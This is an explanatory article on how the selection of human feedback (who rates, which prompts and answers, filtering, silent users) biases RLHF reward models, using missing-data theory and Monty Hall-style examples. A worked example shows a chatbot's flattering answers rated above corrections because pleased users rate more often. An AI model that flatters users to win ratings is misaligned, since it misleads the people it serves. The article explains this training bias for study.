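# How the selection of training feedback biases what a model learns

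## How human feedback becomes a reward model, and where selection enters

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. Developers use it mostly for qualities that nobody can write down as a rule, such as whether a story holds a reader's attention. It became widely known with ChatGPT and is now one of several stages in post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant.

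The judgements in a training set are always a selection from those that people could have made. Someone had to request or volunteer each one, and someone had to think it worth keeping. The selection process is whatever determines these choices. Standard training methods use naive conditioning, meaning that they update on the content of the feedback without accounting for how it was selected. When this is harmless, statisticians call the selection process ignorable, and the theory of missing data gives the exact conditions. Otherwise, naive conditioning changes what the model learns, in a way that depends on how training processes each judgement.

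### From a comparison to a reward

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to get a rental deposit back from a landlord. That request is the prompt. A language model writes two answers. Answer a is a short list of steps, and answer b is a longer and friendlier letter. An annotator reads both and picks a, and that choice is the label.

Real labels are often a little richer than this. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of about 40,000 comparisons built at the chip maker Nvidia. Three to five annotators judged each pair on a six-step scale, from one answer being much better to the other being much better, and justified their choice in a sentence or two. However, developers commonly reduce such scales to a binary signal before training, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). The label is also relative. A label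 in favour of answer a means only that annotators judged it better than answer b, and both may be wrong or both right.

Developers use a reward model to score answers that no person has read. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward r. Developers usually make one by taking a language model and adding a small layer that converts the model's final internal state into that number.

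Turning choices into numbers requires log-odds. If an event has probability p, its odds are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 0.75 means odds of 3, or three to one. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, here about 1.1. A probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, and a probability of 0.25 has log-odds of about −1.1. The sigmoid function, sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns log-odds z back into a probability.

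The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, is the assumption that the log-odds of preferring one answer to another equal the difference of their rewards:

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b))

The formula assumes that every item has a positive strength, and that an item's chance of winning is its own strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Writing each strength as e^r, where r is the item's reward, gives the sigmoid. The predicted chance that a wins is then 50% when the two rewards are equal, 73% when a's reward is higher by 1, and 88% when it is higher by 2. Only the gap matters, so adding 5 to every reward changes none of the predictions. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, point out that the amount added could even differ from prompt to prompt. A reward of 7 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the reward of another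 answer to the same prompt.

Training adjusts the reward model until the labels in the dataset are as probable as it can make them. For each pair it minimizes the loss

−log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

which is about 0.13 if the chosen answer is already ahead by 2 and about 2.13 if it is behind by 2. Imagine that the dataset held 100 labels on the landlord pair, 75 of them for a. The total loss on those labels would be smallest at a gap of 1.1, exactly the log-odds of 75 against 25. So the fitted gap follows the frequencies in the training set, whatever produced them. (In practice a dataset has one label for most pairs, and the reward model has to pool what it can across similar ones.)

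### From a reward to a policy

The policy is the model that will answer users. During this stage it writes answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. The reward model is only a stand-in for people's judgement, though, and enough optimization against it turns up answers that score well for bad reasons. Developers therefore subtract a penalty, with a strength called beta (β), for moving away from the starting model. The policy is trained to maximize

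average r(answer) − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(p/q) over the policy's own answers, where p is an answer's probability under the policy and q is its probability under the starting model. It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and a larger β keeps the policy closer to the starting model.

This problem has an exact solution, which Lambert derives step by step. The best policy gives each answer its starting probability multiplied by e^(r/β), with everything rescaled to sum to one. For two answers to the same prompt, that comes to

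log(policy(a)/policy(b)) = log(start(a)/start(b)) + (r(a) − r(b))/β

Suppose the two landlord answers, a and b, were equally likely at the start, and a's reward is higher by 1.1. The ideal policy then writes a three times as often as b at β = 1, nine times as often at β = 0.5, and about 60,000 times as often at β = 0.1. Actual training runs only approximate this solution, but the arithmetic shows why small errors in a reward model deserve attention. When β is small, a modest gap becomes near-certainty, whether the gap reflects a real preference or an accident of the data.

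Direct preference optimization (DPO) fits the same comparisons without a separate reward model. It replaces r(a) in the Bradley–Terry formula with β × log(policy(a)/start(a)) and trains the policy directly on the resulting loss. The policy then contains an implicit reward learned from the same labels, so which labels were used matters for both DPO and RLHF.

### The case, its label and whether it enters the training set

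We can describe selection with three variables. Let x be the case, consisting of the prompt, the answer or answers being judged, and any other recorded information about them. Let L be the label. For a comparison, L = 1 if the first answer wins and L = 0 if the second does. Many products collect a simpler thumbs up or down on a single answer, in which case L = 1 means thumbs up. (OpenAI used ratings of this kind in a 2025 update to GPT-4o that it withdrew within days.) Let S = 1 if the labelled case enters the training set, and S = 0 if it does not.

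L has a meaning even when S = 0, though in many such cases nobody recorded a label. A user who closes the window without clicking either thumb still had some view of the answer, and L is the thumb they would have clicked. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar make this precise with a method from causal inference. They assign each person a potential label for every prompt and every pair of answers, but a dataset can record only the labels for pairs the person actually saw. The complete data are all of these labels, recorded or not.

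In this notation, a reward model trained on comparisons estimates P(L = 1 | x, S = 1), the chance that the first answer wins among cases selected for the training set. Its developers usually want P(L = 1 | x), the chance among all cases of that kind, but the Bradley–Terry loss does not compare the two.

### Where selection acts

Selection enters at four points on the way to a reward model: who gives feedback, who writes the prompts, which answers are compared, and which labels survive filtering. Outsiders can seldom see all four. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model has come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected them. Nvidia's HelpSteer datasets are the largest recent human preference datasets from a model developer, and they are unusually well documented.

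Everyone who gives feedback has been selected in some way, if only by their own willingness to give it. Wang and colleagues selected more strictly for HelpSteer3-Preference, hiring more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions through two vendors, Scale AI and Translated. Annotators of science questions needed a degree in a relevant subject, those who judged code needed work experience in software engineering, and those who judged other languages had to be fluent in them.

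The team took its prompts for code and for languages other than English from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users had volunteered before April 2023. Prompts for science and general questions came from WildChat, a larger collection that runs to April 2024. The team sampled ShareGPT by language and WildChat by topic and complexity, and removed material that looked unsafe. At least the people who wrote these prompts were not the people who judged the answers. Elsewhere the same people often do both, as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar observe, because chatbot users judge the answers to their own questions.

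Developers then have to choose which two answers an annotator or a reward model will compare. They often prefer answers from the model in training or its close relatives, because they think feedback works best on the kind of text that model produces. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a technical report on another family of Nvidia models, describes a more contrived choice, which was to add pairs in which a stronger model had written the bad answer and a weaker model the good one. One way to get a bad answer from the stronger model was to give it a slightly off-topic version of the prompt. The developers reasoned that the reward model would otherwise find the good and bad answers too easy to tell apart.

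Filtering comes last, after annotators have scored the comparisons. Wang and colleagues discarded any comparison that even one annotator had marked as having no valid answer. For the rest, they kept the three scores that agreed best, and dropped the comparison if those three were still more than two points apart, on the grounds that the task was too subjective or that someone had missed something important. A comparison with scores of −2, 1 and 1 would be dropped at this step. One with scores of −1, 1 and 1 would be kept, but its average rounds to zero, which counts as a tie, and the team left ties out of reward-model training. Both comparisons therefore have S = 0, and the reward model is trained on none of their six scores.

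Choices like these can carry over into later projects that reuse the data. *Nemotron-Cascade* trained its reward model on 82,000 pairs, about 40,000 of them from HelpSteer3. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) also used HelpSteer3 to train its reward model, along with synthetic safety data and votes from Arena, a public website where visitors compare chatbots. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reused that mixture for its RLHF stage.

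### When the feedback is automated

A growing share of feedback no longer comes directly from people, mainly because of cost. Lambert puts a single human preference label at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, and a label from a strong AI model at less than a cent. In the best-known early scheme, Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a language model picks which of two answers better fits a written principle. Other pipelines have a model grade answers against a rubric, a checklist specific to the prompt. In mathematics, the preference can come from checking the final answer, with a correct solution used as the chosen answer and an incorrect one as the rejected answer.

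The reward model has changed too. *Nemotron 3 Nano* uses a generative reward model instead of a Bradley–Terry one, citing several recent findings that generative reward models generalize better. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, such a model compares every pair of answers that the policy writes to a prompt. It reasons through their strengths and weaknesses, scores each for helpfulness, and then ranks them. The developers trained this model with the HelpSteer3 framework, so its scores still depend indirectly on human choices.

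People are still part of the process. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing among its crowd workers' tasks. As a rule of thumb, Lambert says that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels are consistent but more biased. He adds that frontier companies still treat their human data as a competitive advantage, even though academic work finds that synthetic preferences perform comparably.

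Automated feedback raises almost the same questions about selection, since someone still picks the prompts, the pairs and the filter, and chooses an AI judge instead of human raters. The choice of judge can affect training in ways a benchmark does not reveal. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), which describes a system that generates preference data with an AI judge, compared several candidate judges on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. Skywork-Reward-V2, a dedicated reward model, scored higher than the general-purpose Qwen 3 model that the developers eventually adopted. Yet in early experiments, policies fine-tuned on Skywork's scores performed significantly worse.

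## Missing labels: when the reason they are missing can be ignored

Statisticians had to deal with missing labels long before anyone trained a reward model, because people skip survey questions and patients leave clinical trials before the last measurement. In *Missing at Random* (1973), the statistician Donald Rubin noted that most authors assumed such values were "missing at random" and ignored whatever had caused the gaps. In *Inference and Missing Data* (1976), he worked out when it is correct to ignore the cause.

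### A chatbot that flatters

Suppose a chatbot writes 10,000 answers to users who are wrong about something. Half of the answers flatter the user and half correct them. Call an answer good if its user would give it a thumbs up if asked to rate it, and bad if they would give it a thumbs down. Good answers make up 40% of the flattering answers and 60% of the correcting ones.

Few users rate anything. How few depends on the type of answer and on what the user thought of it:

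| Type of answer | User's verdict | Answers | Chance of a rating | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | Good | 2,000 | 10% | 200 |
| Flattering | Bad | 3,000 | 5% | 150 |
| Correcting | Good | 3,000 | 2% | 60 |
| Correcting | Bad | 2,000 | 5% | 100 |

According to the ratings, 57% of flattering answers are good (200 of 350), compared with 37.5% of correcting ones (60 of 160). This is the reverse of the true order, even though each rating is accurate. Users who enjoyed the flattery were twice as likely to rate the answer as users who disliked it, while most users who welcomed a correction left no rating. Collecting ten times as many answers would give the same percentages with more confidence. Checking overall approval would not reveal the problem either, because 51% of the ratings are thumbs up (260 of 510), close to the true figure of 50%.

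### MCAR, MAR and MNAR

As before, x is the case, L is its label, and S = 1 if the labelled case enters the training set. Labels are missing completely at random (MCAR) if P(S = 1 | x, L) is the same for every case. A developer who picks answers by lottery and gets a verdict on each of them has MCAR labels. The labels are missing at random (MAR) if the chance may vary with x but, given x, does not depend on the label:

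P(S = 1 | x, L) = P(S = 1 | x)

Labels are missing not at random (MNAR) if the chance that a label is missing depends on the label L, even given x. The chatbot's ratings are MNAR because a flattering answer has a 10% chance of being rated if it is good and a 5% chance if it is bad.

The name "missing at random" is a little misleading, since a rigid rule can satisfy the condition. Jaeger (2005), in *Ignorability in Statistical and Probabilistic Inference*, gives the example of two medical tests. Doctors always perform the first test, and they perform the second only if the first comes out positive. The second result is not MCAR, because the first result completely determines whether it is missing. But it is MAR. After a negative first test the second result is certain to be missing, whatever it would have been. (The data then contain nothing about how the second test would turn out for these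 patients. Learning that would require overlap, meaning that every relevant kind of case has some chance of entering the data.)

The missing labels in the chatbot example would be MAR if users rated 7% of flattering answers and 3.2% of correcting answers, regardless of what they thought of them. There would still be 350 and 160 ratings, but 140 of the rated flattering answers and 96 of the rated correcting answers would be good. This gives 40% and 60%, which are the true rates.

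The overall share of good answers still comes out wrong, at 46.3% (236 of 510) instead of 50%, because flattering answers are half of all answers but more than two-thirds of the ratings. Weighting each rating of a flattering answer by 1/0.07 and each rating of a correcting answer by 1/0.032 fixes this, giving 2,000 and 3,000 good answers out of 10,000, or 50%. The same weights applied to the original MNAR ratings would move the overall figure from 51% to 47.3%, further from the truth, and would leave the figures for the two types of answer as wrong as before.

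Whether labels are MAR also depends on what the developers recorded. If they had kept the ratings from the MAR version but not the type of answer, the data would show only that users rated 236 of the 5,000 good answers (4.7%) and 274 of the 5,000 bad ones (5.5%). Nothing in the remaining data would explain that difference, so the labels would be MNAR, even though users had behaved the same way.

### Why the selection process drops out

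The likelihood is the probability of the data that the analyst has, viewed as a function of the unknown parameters. Let θ be the parameters of interest, here the share of good answers of each type. Let φ be the parameters of the selection process, here the chances of a rating. Each rated answer contributes this factor to the likelihood:

P(L | x, θ) × P(S = 1 | x, L, φ)

For an unrated answer the label is unknown, so its factor is a sum over the two possible labels:

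P(L = 1 | x, θ) × P(S = 0 | x, L = 1, φ) + P(L = 0 | x, θ) × P(S = 0 | x, L = 0, φ)

Under MAR the chance of no rating is the same in both terms, so we can take it outside the sum. That leaves the probabilities of a good and a bad answer, which add up to 1. The unrated answers therefore contribute nothing that involves θ, and the whole likelihood splits in two:

likelihood(θ, φ) = [product over rated answers of P(L | x, θ)] × [product over all answers of P(S | x, φ)]

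The first bracket is the likelihood that naive conditioning uses. For the flattering answers in the MAR version, with θ now just their share of good answers and φ their chance of a rating, the formula becomes

θ^140 × (1 − θ)^210 × φ^350 × (1 − φ)^4650

This is largest at θ = 140/350 = 40%, whatever the value of φ.

In the MNAR version the split fails. Let a be the chance of a rating for a good flattering answer and b the chance for a bad one. The likelihood is then

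(θa)^200 × ((1 − θ)b)^150 × (1 − θa − (1 − θ)b)^4650

The last factor, from the 4,650 silent users, contains θ, a and b together. Naive conditioning omits this factor, which gives an estimate of 57%. An analyst who knew that a = 10% and b = 5% could keep it, and the likelihood would then peak at exactly θ = 40%. But analysts seldom know a and b, and the same data fit a = b = 7% with θ = 57% equally well. The discussion of detection covers what analysts can still learn when they don't know a and b.

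### The distinctness condition

Rubin also requires the two sets of parameters to be distinct, meaning that any value of θ can go with any value of φ. Bayesian inference, which updates a prior distribution over the parameters using the data, also requires θ and φ to be independent in that prior. According to *A fresh look at ignorability for likelihood inference* (2018), distinctness amounts to the analyst having no relationship between θ and φ to enforce.

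Distinctness would fail if, for example, the developers knew that users rate a type of answer more often when that type is better on the whole. The labels could still be MAR, since a good flattering answer might be no more likely to get a rating than a bad one. But the fact that users rated 350 of 5,000 flattering answers would then be evidence about how good flattering answers are, and naive conditioning ignores it. Jaeger (2005), in *Ignorability for Categorical Data*, restates Rubin's proof to show what each condition contributes. With φ set to its best-fitting value, MAR makes the full likelihood equal to the naive one multiplied by a factor, and distinctness guarantees that this factor is the same for every θ.

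MAR matters far more in practice than distinctness. According to *Missing at Random and Ignorability for Inferences About Subsets of Parameters* (Little and Zanganeh, 2013), likelihood inference that ignores the selection process is still valid when MAR holds but distinctness fails, though it does not use all the information in the data. Little and Zanganeh add that analysts may reasonably accept that loss, because recovering the information requires a correct model of the selection process.

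Rubin called his conditions the weakest general ones under which ignoring the process always leads to correct inferences. Particular problems can get by with less. Little and Zanganeh describe clinical trials in which patients drop out because of their outcomes, and yet the remaining patients still give a valid estimate of how the treatment changes the log-odds of an outcome. This works if treatment and outcome have additive effects on the log-odds of staying in the trial. With flexible models there is less room for such luck. Lu and Copas (2004), in *Missing at random, likelihood ignorability and model completeness*, show that for a complete family of distributions, frequentist inference from the naive likelihood is valid only if the selection process is MAR. (A family is complete if no function of the data averages zero under every member, apart from zero itself.)

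### When the unrated answers are gone too

Reward-model training uses only the labelled cases, and developers may not even have kept the others. In that case x is missing along with L, and because x influences selection, the data as a whole are no longer MAR. Fortunately this does not matter for a model that only predicts L from x. By Bayes' rule,

P(L = 1 | x, S = 1) = P(L = 1 | x) × P(S = 1 | x, L = 1) / P(S = 1 | x)

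and the fraction on the right is 1 if selection does not depend on the label given x. For the flattering answers in the MNAR version it is 10%/7%, which turns 40% into 57%.

Rabe-Hesketh and Skrondal (2023), in *Ignoring Non-ignorable Missingness*, explain that a regression can still be valid for the selected cases if, given the predictors, selection does not depend on the outcome. For example, a regression that uses income as a predictor can be valid for those who reported their income, even if whether they reported it depends on how much they earn. They note that many authors nevertheless require data to be missing completely at random (MCAR) for this kind of analysis.

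In the MAR version, a developer who discarded the unrated answers could still learn the share of good answers within each type (40% and 60%), but not the overall share (50%), because the developer could not tell from the ratings how common each type was. A separate log showing that half of all answers flattered the user would be enough to recover the overall share. Little and Zanganeh analyse the same situation in surveys, where a census can supply the proportion of each group.

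Rabe-Hesketh and Skrondal assume throughout that the model is correctly specified, which is a strong assumption for a reward model. A reward model that could not distinguish flattery from correction would learn 46.3% for both types, even though the labels are missing at random given the type.

### The data in hand and the data that might have been

Rubin's definition applies only to the data the analyst has. It holds the observed values and the actual pattern of gaps fixed, and varies only the values that the missing labels could take. Many later authors, some of them citing Rubin, used the same name for a stronger condition, in which the requirement must hold for every dataset and every pattern of gaps that could have occurred. *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* (Seaman, Galati and colleagues, 2013) calls Rubin's version "realised MAR" and the stronger one "everywhere MAR". *Clarifying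 missing at random and related definitions* (Mealli and Rubin, 2015) calls the stronger one "missing always at random".

The statisticians Daniel Heitjan and Peter Diggle disagreed in print because of this ambiguity. Heitjan described a study in which a measurement could go missing with a probability that depended on its value, but in which every measurement was recorded. Heitjan said the data were MAR, and Diggle said they were not. Heitjan was right by Rubin's definition, since there were no missing values for anything to depend on. Diggle was thinking of everywhere MAR, which fails here because other runs of the study would have had gaps that depended on the missing values.

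Suppose a chatbot is tested with 20 users, and dissatisfied users are less likely to leave a rating, but this time all 20 leave one. A Bayesian can ignore the selection process, because the update depends only on the data actually observed. A frequentist judges a method by how it would perform over many repetitions, and most repetitions would miss ratings from some dissatisfied users and so overstate satisfaction.

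Seaman and colleagues work out which condition is enough for each kind of inference:

| Kind of inference | Sufficient for ignoring the selection process |
|---|---|
| Best-fitting values and likelihood ratios for the data in hand | Realised MAR and distinct parameters |
| Bayesian posterior | Realised MAR and independent priors for θ and φ |
| Standard errors, confidence intervals and tests that use the likelihood | Everywhere MAR and distinct parameters |
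| Frequentist inference in general, over repetitions with the same pattern of gaps | Realised MCAR |

Under everywhere MAR, analysts should calculate standard errors from the observed information, which is the curvature of the likelihood for the data they have. The expected information averages that curvature over possible datasets. Calculating this average from the naive likelihood is appropriate only under everywhere MCAR.

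Everywhere MAR is necessary for any developer who expects the same feedback button to produce a good reward model again next month, because that expectation depends on how the method performs over repetitions. This applies even if the developer fits one reward model to one dataset and never computes a confidence interval. Seaman and colleagues stress that everywhere MAR is untestable and that people often underestimate how restrictive it is.

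### Labels that may not exist

All of this assumes that a missing label has a definite value, but sometimes it has none. A trial that measures quality of life a year after surgery has nothing to measure in a patient who died after six months. The National Academies' *The Prevention and Treatment of Missing Data in Clinical Trials* (2010) tells trial teams to document why each observation is missing, partly because the reason can show whether the observation is well defined. Surveys have the same problem. Kroh (2004), in *Taking "Don't Knows" as Valid Responses*, points out that some people give no answer because the question does not apply to them. Standard methods of filling the gaps then replace a valid response with a guess at what the person would have answered if the question had applied.

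Preferences about AI answers may be a case of this kind. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that the labels in RLHF datasets often do not reflect genuine preferences. They draw on sixty years of behavioural science, which found that people answer survey questions on which they have no opinion and construct many preferences on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. If this is true of labels that annotators gave, it is a greater problem for labels that nobody asked for. A user who closed the window without forming a view has no unrecorded rating, so it makes no sense to ask whether the chance of recording a rating depended on its value.

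Ghafouri and colleagues draw their evidence from people who judged the same thing more than once. In PRISM, a dataset of scores for chatbot answers, they found 683 pairs of nearly identical items scored by the same annotator. In 136 of these pairs, the two scores were at least 15 points apart, and in 44 of those 136, the prompt, answer and model were exactly the same. One annotator scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 at different times. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute 25 of the 44 cases to annotators having no preference and 14 to preferences constructed on the spot. Wording also affected scores. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, one annotator rated a request for help with sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 out of 100 for harm, and rated the same request 0 when it was worded differently.

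These results do not show that most labels are empty. In all 44 cases the annotator had been inconsistent, and about four-fifths of the nearly identical pairs in PRISM were less than 15 points apart. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons, particularly those with a clear difference in quality, probably rest on stable preferences.

The theory of missing data requires L to have a probability distribution given x. A response that someone makes up on the spot has one, so users need not have settled opinions. Developers could define L as the thumb a user would click if a box requiring a choice appeared right after the answer. For a user with no view, L is then like the result of a coin toss that never took place, and the share of good answers is the share of thumbs up that the box would have collected from everyone. Ghafouri and colleagues partly support this view. They allow that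 an annotator who prefers one answer in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and that training on it can be defensible, but they object that such a model cannot tell a weak preference from none. Defining L this way also ties it to one particular box, so a different wording or a day's delay would define a different label.

Developers who care about the difference can give L a third value, "no view". In an example with 5,000 users who got flattering answers, 1,000 have no view and never click. Of the other 4,000, 40% judge their answer good and 60% judge it bad, and both groups click at the same rate. The label is now MNAR, because one of its values is never recorded. The ratings still show 40% good, which is correct for the users who have a view. But anyone who applies that 40% to all 5,000 users will wrongly conclude that 2,000 liked their answer, when only 1,600 did.

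However, we cannot tell from silence who belongs in that third group. Lee and Kanazawa (2000), in *Handling "Don't Know" Survey Responses*, studied Japanese voters who answered "don't know" when asked which party they supported. Because they were concerned that some people had an attitude but did not express it, they treated these responses as missing in a way that depends on the hidden answer. Chatbot feedback missing in this way would be the original MNAR problem again.

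Discarding labels that seem to have no preference behind them is also a form of selection, and it may not be ignorable. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average than the other half, and removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is associated with more permissive judgements. But an annotator who scores nearly everything close to 100 will also look consistent, so the filter may favour severe annotators as well as careful ones. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is an open question whether such filtering produces better reward models.

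## Partial observations: coarsening at random

So far, each label has been either recorded or missing, but much feedback is only partly recorded. A reviewer may name one fault in an answer that has several, or pick the best of four answers and leave the rest unranked. Heitjan and Rubin (1991), in *Ignorability and Coarse Data*, extended the theory of missing data to partial observations in general, including rounded numbers. They represented each observation as the set of all possible versions of the complete data that are consistent with it. A recorded thumbs up is the set {good}, and an unrated answer is the set {good, bad}, since either label is possible.

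A report of the set U gives a learner two facts. The actual state is in U, and somebody reported U when they might have reported something else that was also true. Jaeger observes that people who work with probabilistic models usually try to avoid distinguishing between these facts, because doing so makes both the modelling and the computation harder. Naive conditioning uses only the first fact. It rules out the states outside U and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged.

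### An evaluator who never rejects the model's answer

Suppose a question has three possible answers, A, B and C, and the learner assigns each the same probability of being correct. The model picks A. An evaluator who knows the correct answer must then reject a wrong one, but the form offers only B and C. The evaluator rejects B. How likely is C to be correct?

Suppose there are 300 such questions, and each answer is correct in 100 of them. When C is correct, the evaluator has to reject B, and when B is correct, the evaluator has to reject C. When A is correct, the evaluator can reject either, and we assume a coin toss decides, so B is rejected in 50 of those cases. C is therefore correct in 100 of the 150 cases where the evaluator rejects B, which makes the probability of C 2/3 and leaves A at 1/3. Naive conditioning would only remove B and give A and C 1/2 each.

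This is the Monty Hall puzzle, with answers in place of doors. In the original, a contestant picks one of three doors, hoping to find a car behind it. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat and lets the contestant switch. A contestant who switches wins the car two times out of three.

Here, naive conditioning raises the probability of A from 1/3 to 1/2 whichever answer the evaluator rejects, so the learner could have predicted the increase before hearing anything. In *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions* (1992), the statistician Glenn Shafer works through an equivalent puzzle about three prisoners and a guard. He warns that people who condition on whatever information they receive may be open to manipulation by those who supply it. An evaluator could make the learner trust A more, without saying anything false, by always rejecting a wrong alternative.

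The right update depends on how the evaluator decides what to say. Here are four evaluators who all make the same report, "B is wrong":

| How the evaluator chooses | Chance of "B is wrong" if A is correct | Chance of "B is wrong" if C is correct | Probability of C after the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says whether B is correct | 100% | 100% | 1/2 |
| Rejects either wrong answer, by coin toss | 50% | 50% | 1/2 |
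| Never rejects A, and tosses a coin if A is correct | 50% | 100% | 2/3 |
| Never rejects A, and rejects C whenever possible | 0% | 100% | 1 |

The example of the evaluator who may reject any wrong answer, including the model's, is based on a variant of the Monty Hall puzzle in Jaeger's paper. In that variant, the host opens a door before the contestant has announced a choice, and switching brings no advantage.

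### The exact condition

In the table, naive conditioning is right whenever "B is wrong" is equally likely whether A or C is correct. Heitjan and Rubin called the general form of this condition coarsening at random (CAR). A selection process satisfies CAR if, for every report U that it can produce,

P(U reported | w) is the same for every possible state w in U

MAR is the special case in which a report either gives a value exactly or leaves it out.

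Grünwald and Halpern, in *Updating Probabilities* (2003), prove that naive conditioning is correct exactly when CAR holds, a result they credit to Gill, van der Laan and Robins. The proof is short. It assumes that evaluators are accurate, so that they never report a set that leaves out the true state. By Bayes' rule, the correct probability of a state w in U after the report is

P(w | U reported) = P(w) × P(U reported | w) / P(U reported)

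Naive conditioning gives P(w)/P(U) instead, where P(U) is the total probability of the states in U. Because evaluators report U only when it is true, P(U reported) equals P(U) × P(U reported | U true). Dividing the correct probability by the naive one therefore gives

correct / naive = P(U reported | w) / P(U reported | U true)

The denominator is the average of the numerator over the states in U, weighted by their probabilities. If the numerator is the same for every state in U, it equals this average, so the ratio is 1 and naive conditioning is correct. Conversely, if naive conditioning is correct for every state in U, the ratio is always 1, so the numerator equals the average in every state and cannot vary. This holds for each report separately, so naive conditioning is correct for all reports exactly when the process satisfies CAR.

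For the evaluator who never rejects A, the numerator for C is 1 and the average over A and C is 3/4. Multiplying the naive 1/2 by their ratio, 4/3, gives 2/3.

Shafer had identified the underlying problem in 1985. His later summary, *Comment* (2021), restates his claim that updating on a proposition is legitimate only if a protocol had singled it out in advance as something we might learn. A protocol is a set of rules for what we will learn and when. *Monty Hall drives a wedge between Judy Benjamin and the Sleeping Beauty* (2010) turns the claim into advice to update on the fact that you learned the proposition, as one of many you might have learned.

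Shafer illustrates this with a fixed sequence of yes-or-no observations. Three such observations have eight possible combined outcomes, which form 256 sets. But someone following the sequence can only be at one of 15 points, counting the start and the eight possible endpoints. Most of the 256 sets are things this person will never learn, so a rule for updating on any set is too general.

Bayesians often reply that one should condition on everything, including the fact of having received the report. Shafer answers that this presupposes a protocol, which people often cannot supply. Even in the Monty Hall example, we had to assume a coin toss when A is correct, and nothing in the evaluator's report supports that assumption. CAR is attractive because it would let a learner avoid such assumptions.

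### Which reports are safe together

CAR holds whatever the evaluator's habits if the form is designed so that no two of the possible reports can be true at once. The evaluator then has no choice about what to say, so each report has probability 1 in every state that fits it. A form that always asks whether B is correct meets this condition. Grünwald and Halpern prove that no other design guarantees CAR.

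When reports overlap, they offer a test that requires knowing only which reports are possible in which states. Under CAR, each report has a single probability in every state that fits it. Call this c. The evaluator always reports something, so in each state the values of c for the reports that fit must add up to 1. For the evaluator who never rejects A, this means:

- if B is correct, c("C is wrong") = 1
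- if C is correct, c("B is wrong") = 1
- if A is correct, c("B is wrong") + c("C is wrong") = 1

No numbers satisfy all three equations, so naive conditioning cannot be correct for both reports, whatever the probability that the evaluator rejects B rather than C when A is correct. If the evaluator always rejects B in that case, naive conditioning on "B is wrong" is correct. But "C is wrong" then proves that B is correct, while naive conditioning still gives B a probability of only 1/2.

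The learner's initial probabilities do not appear in these equations. Grünwald and Halpern point out that, for a given set of possible states and reports, CAR is achievable either for all initial probabilities or for none.

Jaeger found a shortcut that often makes the equations unnecessary. CAR fails if one state allows every report that another state allows, plus at least one more. The shared reports' values of c already add up to 1, so the extra report would take the total above 1. In the Monty Hall example, "C is wrong" is the only possible report when B is correct, but both reports are possible when A is correct.

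This shortcut rules out CAR for an ordinary kind of feedback. Suppose a reviewer reads 1,000 answers, of which 200 have only fault 1, 200 have only fault 2, 100 have both, and 500 have neither. The reviewer names one fault in each faulty answer. If an answer has only fault 1, the reviewer can name only fault 1, but if it has both, the reviewer can name either.

If the reviewer tosses a coin to decide which fault to report when both are present, there are 250 reports of fault 1, and 50 of those answers have both faults. An answer reported for fault 1 therefore has both with probability 20%. Naive conditioning gives 33%, because 100 of the 300 answers with fault 1 also have fault 2. If the reviewer instead always reports fault 1 when both are present, 33% is correct for reports of fault 1. But naive conditioning also gives 33% for reports of fault 2, and none of those answers have both. Naive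 conditioning gives the wrong probability for both reports if the reviewer sometimes picks fault 1 and sometimes fault 2 when both are present, for example by naming the one that seems more serious.

The figure of 33% applies to a learner that already knows how common each combination of faults is. A learner that has to estimate this from the reports can do much worse. The EM algorithm, a standard method for incomplete data, divides each report among the states that fit it, in proportion to the current estimates, and then recalculates the estimates. Jaeger notes that its use depends on CAR. Suppose we start it from the true figures and apply it to the coin-tossing reviewer's 250 reports of fault 1, 250 reports of fault 2 and 500 clean answers. The estimated share of answers with both faults rises from 10% to 17% after one round, then to 25%, 33% and 40%, and it approaches 50%, which would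 mean that every faulty answer has both faults. This is the best fit under naive conditioning, because an answer with both faults fits either report, so assigning all faulty answers to that state makes both reports as probable as possible. Giving the reviewer a separate box to tick for each fault would prevent this, because each of the four possible results would fit only one state.

CAR is not much easier to satisfy when the list of faults is longer. Grünwald and Halpern work out every case with three possible reports. For a reviewer who names one fault from a list of three, their result means that CAR can hold only if every faulty answer has the same number of faults, or if one particular fault always occurs alone and the other two always occur together.

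CAR can also fail when Jaeger's shortcut finds nothing wrong. In an example adapted from his paper, a reviewer has six stock comments for five kinds of answer:

| Kind of answer | Comments that fit |
|---|---|
| V | 1, 2, 3 |
| W | 4, 5, 6 |
| X | 1, 4 |
| Y | 2, 5 |
| Z | 3, 6 |

No row contains all the comments of another. But kinds V and W together contain each comment once, so under CAR the six values of c would have to add up to 2. Kinds X, Y and Z together also contain each comment once, so the same six values would have to add up to 3.

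Jaeger proves that CAR is possible exactly when no conflict of this general type arises, which means that two conditions must hold for every pair of lists of states, with repeats allowed. If every report fits equally many states in both lists, the lists must be equally long. If some reports fit fewer states in one list than in the other, and none fits more, that list must be shorter.

### Lotteries and coin tosses

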